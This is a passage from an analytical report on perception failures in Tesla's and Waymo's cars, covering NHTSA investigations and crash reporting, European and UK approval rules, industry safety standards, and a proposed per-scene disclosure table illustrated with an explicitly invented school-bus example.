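Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it might have prevented them. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable percentage, and the true share of crashes that the update might affect could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 65%.

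There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing all such crashes in the same way, and the agency believes the count is missing some as a result. Labelling, usually discussed as a training problem, here also limited the company's ability to find its failures afterwards. A search for crashes in fog, for example, will miss a recording that nobody has labelled as foggy.

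In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the repair. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests the size of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the warning software, and how many examples in each show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also requests the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and missed cases, as well as the thresholds and the reasons for any change to them. NHTSA also asked about a change in 2024, when Tesla turned a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and about which poor conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

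Tesla has also described a new way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, and said it removes the problem of glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it. Raw sensor readings could well preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses in bright light, but no processing can reveal a vehicle if fog stops its light from reaching the camera.

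In its letter, NHTSA also lists public statements by Tesla and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla calculated that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concluded that its system can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". The conclusion doesn't follow from the distance. NHTSA calls fog, glare and dust relatively common, and the fleet must have driven through a great deal of fog in its 16.7 billion supervised miles.

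### How much the incidents prove

Waymo's failures are compatible with its low crash rate. Its report on the school bus recall lists no collisions, and the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes caused none. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes the freeway incidents, because it covers only surface streets.

The lack of collisions is only partly reassuring. Eleven incidents without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident, and the true limit is higher because several of the incidents happened together. A worker on foot in a closed lane relies on cars staying out of it. California's regulator was right not to wait for an injury before acting, even though Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on average.

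Not every public incident is a failure of perception. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles per hour to below 6, which would have removed nearly 90% of its kinetic energy. NHTSA records minor injuries and is examining whether the car was cautious enough with so many children nearby. If Waymo's account is correct, the open question is how fast a car should drive past a spot where a child might be hidden, which more training images of children would not answer.

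Public incidents are also a biased sample, much like the clips that a fleet uploads. Drivers and passengers on a school bus can notice a violation, police and workers are present in closed lanes, and a robotaxi stuck in a flood draws photographers. But nobody notices when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. The public record therefore probably underrepresents perception failures that have no visible effect, relative to visible breaches of traffic rules. Most of Waymo's known failures involve planning at least in part, but this is only weak evidence that its perception is sound.

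The sample also covers companies unevenly. Waymo owns and monitors its cars, and operates in cities where the public watches them closely, while a Tesla driver who brakes in time may leave no public record. The detailed cases here also come from one country, whose regulator publishes recall reports and letters to manufacturers. Developers elsewhere, including in China, could have the same weaknesses without a comparable record. Ranking developers by their number of recalls would therefore be misleading, because it would favor companies that don't look for or report their failures over those that do.

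## What developers would have to disclose

To judge whether a driverless car detects stopped school buses, an outsider needs to know how many the car has encountered and how many it failed to detect. US federal crash data contain neither number. European regulators see more of a developer's evidence before they approve a car, but they publish little of it.

### Crash reports in the United States

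American manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal agency approves them before sale. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They have five days after learning of a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies with automated driving systems, such as Waymo, must also report other crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and most minor crashes. Companies with supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's, don't have to report either of these. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

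The order counts people in wheelchairs as vulnerable road users, so companies must report when one of their cars hits someone in a wheelchair. They don't have to report near misses, such as a car failing to detect that person and passing half a metre away, or how far their cars drive. According to the senators' letter from Senator Markey's office, NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

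Rare scenes make even early warning difficult. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for a defect it can link to a pattern of losses. If a hundred different weaknesses each cause one crash, there may be no such pattern.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*, which relays an investigation by Electrek, reports that Tesla withholds them in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost nothing.

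These fields can determine whether a crash counts as evidence about perception. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and were hit from behind, and both drivers died. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* reports that the public records show a driver assistance system engaged and, in the Florida case, a speed of zero, but not why the car stopped. The car may have braked because of a false positive, or the system may have stopped it because the driver fell asleep or became ill. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also ask what the public can learn from redacted records.

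The senators want companies to disclose miles driven, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations and sudden stops. These disclosures would make crash rates much easier to compare. They would also record cases where a car passes a school bus, but not how many school buses the cars encountered. Developers may already hold some of this evidence. The letter cites former Tesla labellers who told Reuters they had seen recordings of cars nearly hitting children.

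NHTSA has not moved towards the senators' list. In 2026 it asked to renew the reporting programme for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies. It is also planning performance tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026, promises the first federal safety standards for such competency, but these are still only plans.

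California requires more disclosure. Companies that test there must report collisions within ten days, and for years they have also filed annual reports of *disengagements*, when a test driver took over or the software gave up control. Waymo's reports included a category for perception discrepancies, which is about the closest any of these rules has come to producing public data on perception errors. But the reports cover only test driving, and a cautious test driver takes over more often. Zhao and colleagues call disengagement rates a rough measure that is open to selective bias. In 2025 the state set out to replace disengagement reports with reports on system failures and stranded cars. Before deployment, a company must also certify that its tests show the car is safe and submit a summary of those tests.

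### Approval in Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety argument, tests in a set of traffic scenarios, and evidence that any simulation used is credible. Manufacturers also have to report safety-related events after approval.

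The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death by the RAND formula, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. A manufacturer therefore has to rely mostly on other evidence, and its choice of scenarios matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues complained in 2022 that existing regulations required checks only on "a number of scenarios that are critical".

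UN Regulation 171 covers supervised driver assistance. It combines an audit with track and road tests, and requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under it in April 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The public therefore doesn't know which rare scenes the regulator considered. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which negotiators had drafted by early 2026, also relies on a safety argument, tests and monitoring.

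Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It makes a company responsible for how its authorised vehicles drive, and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Much of the detail on evidence is still to come, because the government plans to have the full system in force only in the second half of 2027.

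| Rules | Crashes | Safety argument | Scenario tests | Perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | yes, partly public | no | no | only if a crash description mentions them |
| California | yes, public | company's own certification | summary of company's tests | some, from test driving |
| EU regulation 2022/1426 | yes, to the authority | yes, audited | yes | no public failure rates |
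| UN Regulation 171 | yes, to the authority | yes, audited | yes | no public failure rates |
| UK Act of 2024 | powers to require reports | yes, details to come | details to come | details to come |

### What the standards ask for

Engineers also work to industry standards. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely:

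| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a pedestrian on a crosswalk at noon, tested many times | a pedestrian in front of a low sun, whom tests show the car misses |
| Unknown | an odd vehicle that nobody has tested but the car would avoid | a person in a yellow raincoat, before anyone notices that the car misses them |

Testing uncovers previously unknown scenarios. Developers then deal with the unsafe ones by repairing the system or barring the car from driving in those conditions. Abrecht and colleagues explain that developers also have to monitor cars in use to check their estimate of the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. Developers set their own criteria for what is acceptable, and they can follow the standard without publishing any of the results.

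UL 4600 calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Koopman, who helped write the standard, and Widen note that it gives those who write a safety case latitude to define "safe". The standard's *safety performance indicators* make the argument easier to test. Each one compares a measurement with a threshold that supports a particular claim. If a company claims that its cars miss fewer than one in 1,000 extended stop arms, and the measured rate is three in 1,000, the claim is wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

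ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive requirements for their training and test data from the system's safety requirements, check the data for gaps and errors, and keep the data up to date. These steps directly address many of the problems with selection and labels. But all three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none requires a company to publish its results.

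### One row of a useful disclosure

To answer the coverage question, developers would have to disclose a row of data for each scene class. The table shows an invented row for a stopped school bus with its stop arm extended, set vertically for readability. A failure means the perception system did not report the extended arm early enough for a normal stop, regardless of what the car then did. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

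| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Encounters and failures on the road | 4,000 encounters at 700 places, 12 failures: 0.30% (0.17% to 0.52%) |
| Before and after the last fix | 9 failures in 1,000 encounters, then 3 in 3,000 |
| New kinds of failure | 4 in the 10 million miles before the fix, 1 in the 30 million after |
| Held-out scenes chosen by an outsider, current software | 9 failures in 300: 3.0% (1.6% to 5.6%) |
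| Synthetic share of training examples | 40%: 30% from a game engine with six bus models, 10% from a world model |
| Road failures that also occurred in simulation | 8 of 12: 67% (39% to 86%) |

The overall failure rate of 0.30% is misleading because it mixes two versions of the software. The rate was 0.9% before the fix and 0.1% after it. If the fix had made no difference, the chance of three or fewer of the 12 failures falling in the later period would be about one in 2,500, so the fix almost certainly helped. The true rate for the current version could still be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.29%, so these results don't support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000.

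The current software failed 30 times as often on the outsider's scenes as on the road. The outsider may have chosen hard cases that are rare on the road, such as stop arms half hidden by a tree at dusk. A more worrying possibility is that the company's road count is incomplete. If its software logs an encounter only when the network detects a school bus, any bus the network misses completely is left out of both the failures and the encounters. The company should therefore explain how it found the encounters, for example by using bus timetables and having people check a random sample of recordings.

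The remaining entries help locate the problem. If most of the nine failures involve buses unlike the six in the game engine, the simulated data may have a content gap. The simulation also missed four of the 12 real failures, so even a million simulated encounters without a failure would not be strong evidence that the car is safe around school buses.

The rate of new kinds of failure has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.03 per million miles. This suggests that the company has found most of the common problems with school buses on the roads where it drives, but the rate does not cover scene classes missing from the list. The company should therefore publish the same rate for the whole fleet, including failures that fit no listed class, as a rough estimate of how often kinds of failure it has not yet seen will occur.

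Readers could then calculate coverage from all the rows. Suppose there are 200 classes, and the evidence shows a failure rate below 1% in 150 of them. Those 150 might account for 99% of encounters but only 60% of the serious injuries that would result if the car failed every time. Coverage would then be 99% weighted by exposure and 60% weighted by risk. A class with no encounters and no tests has to stay in the table, because leaving it out would make coverage look better.

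### What companies publish now

Waymo and Tesla both publish mileage and crash figures. But neither publishes a regular table showing how often its cars encounter each class of scene and how often their perception fails there, or says how much of the training data for its deployed cars is synthetic.

Some of the other items are already partly available. Waymo's recall reports list incidents before a fix, but not the number of encounters needed to calculate a rate. Waymo also releases recordings of unusual scenes, but most published scores on them are for researchers' networks. Outside organizations such as IIHS and Euro NCAP choose tests for emergency braking, though carmakers know the procedures in advance. NHTSA's July 2026 request to Tesla about its poor-visibility warnings comes closest to the invented row, but it concerns one system under investigation, and Tesla's answers go to the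 agency.

### Objections and possible answers

Companies can reasonably object that their training data and methods are trade secrets. A competitor could learn something from the exact mixture of real and simulated data, but much less from the fact that a car missed 12 of 4,000 stop arms. Developers could publish the failure rates and show the rest to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should still publish its reasons for accepting the evidence, or the public will be in the same position as with the sealed Dutch review. NHTSA could also be stricter about redactions, since its order already says confidentiality requests should be narrow and don't guarantee secrecy.

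Publishing a test also encourages developers to train for it. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg, in a story republished by Claims Journal, that he wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That aim is fair, but a fixed list of scenes would measure how well developers had prepared for it. A regulator could instead publish the scene classes and the permitted failure rate but keep the scenes secret, much as learner drivers know the rules of the road but not the route of their test. The regulator would have to replace the scenes regularly, because each result reveals something about them.

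Secret test recordings are harder to use than secret exam questions because every company's cars have different sensors, and images from one car may not fairly test a network trained on another's cameras. An outsider could stage the scenes on a track, which is slow, or select them from each company's own unlabelled recordings before the company trains on them. Selecting from recordings is cheaper, but it can't supply a scene that the company's cars have never encountered.

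Companies may also define scene classes differently. One might count every stopped school bus within sensor range, while another might count only those its car has to stop for. With the same 12 failures, the first might report a failure rate of 0.3% over 4,000 encounters, and the second 1.2% over 1,000. NHTSA says that companies have confused even basic categories, reporting driver assistance as automated driving and the reverse. Shared definitions would help, especially if an auditor had every company sort the same sample of recordings. The definitions would need regular revision as new kinds of scene appeared.

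Privacy matters most for the rarest classes. Recordings show faces, number plates and homes, and a table row about one wheelchair user in a small town could identify that person even without a picture. ClubAlfa describes how Electrek matched Tesla's redacted reports to particular fatal crashes by comparing the place, time and vehicle with police records. Companies could publish counts for large regions, combine very small groups, and let only auditors see the recordings. Combining groups hides some of the detail that outsiders need, so auditors should check the small groups separately and report whether any has an unusually high failure rate.
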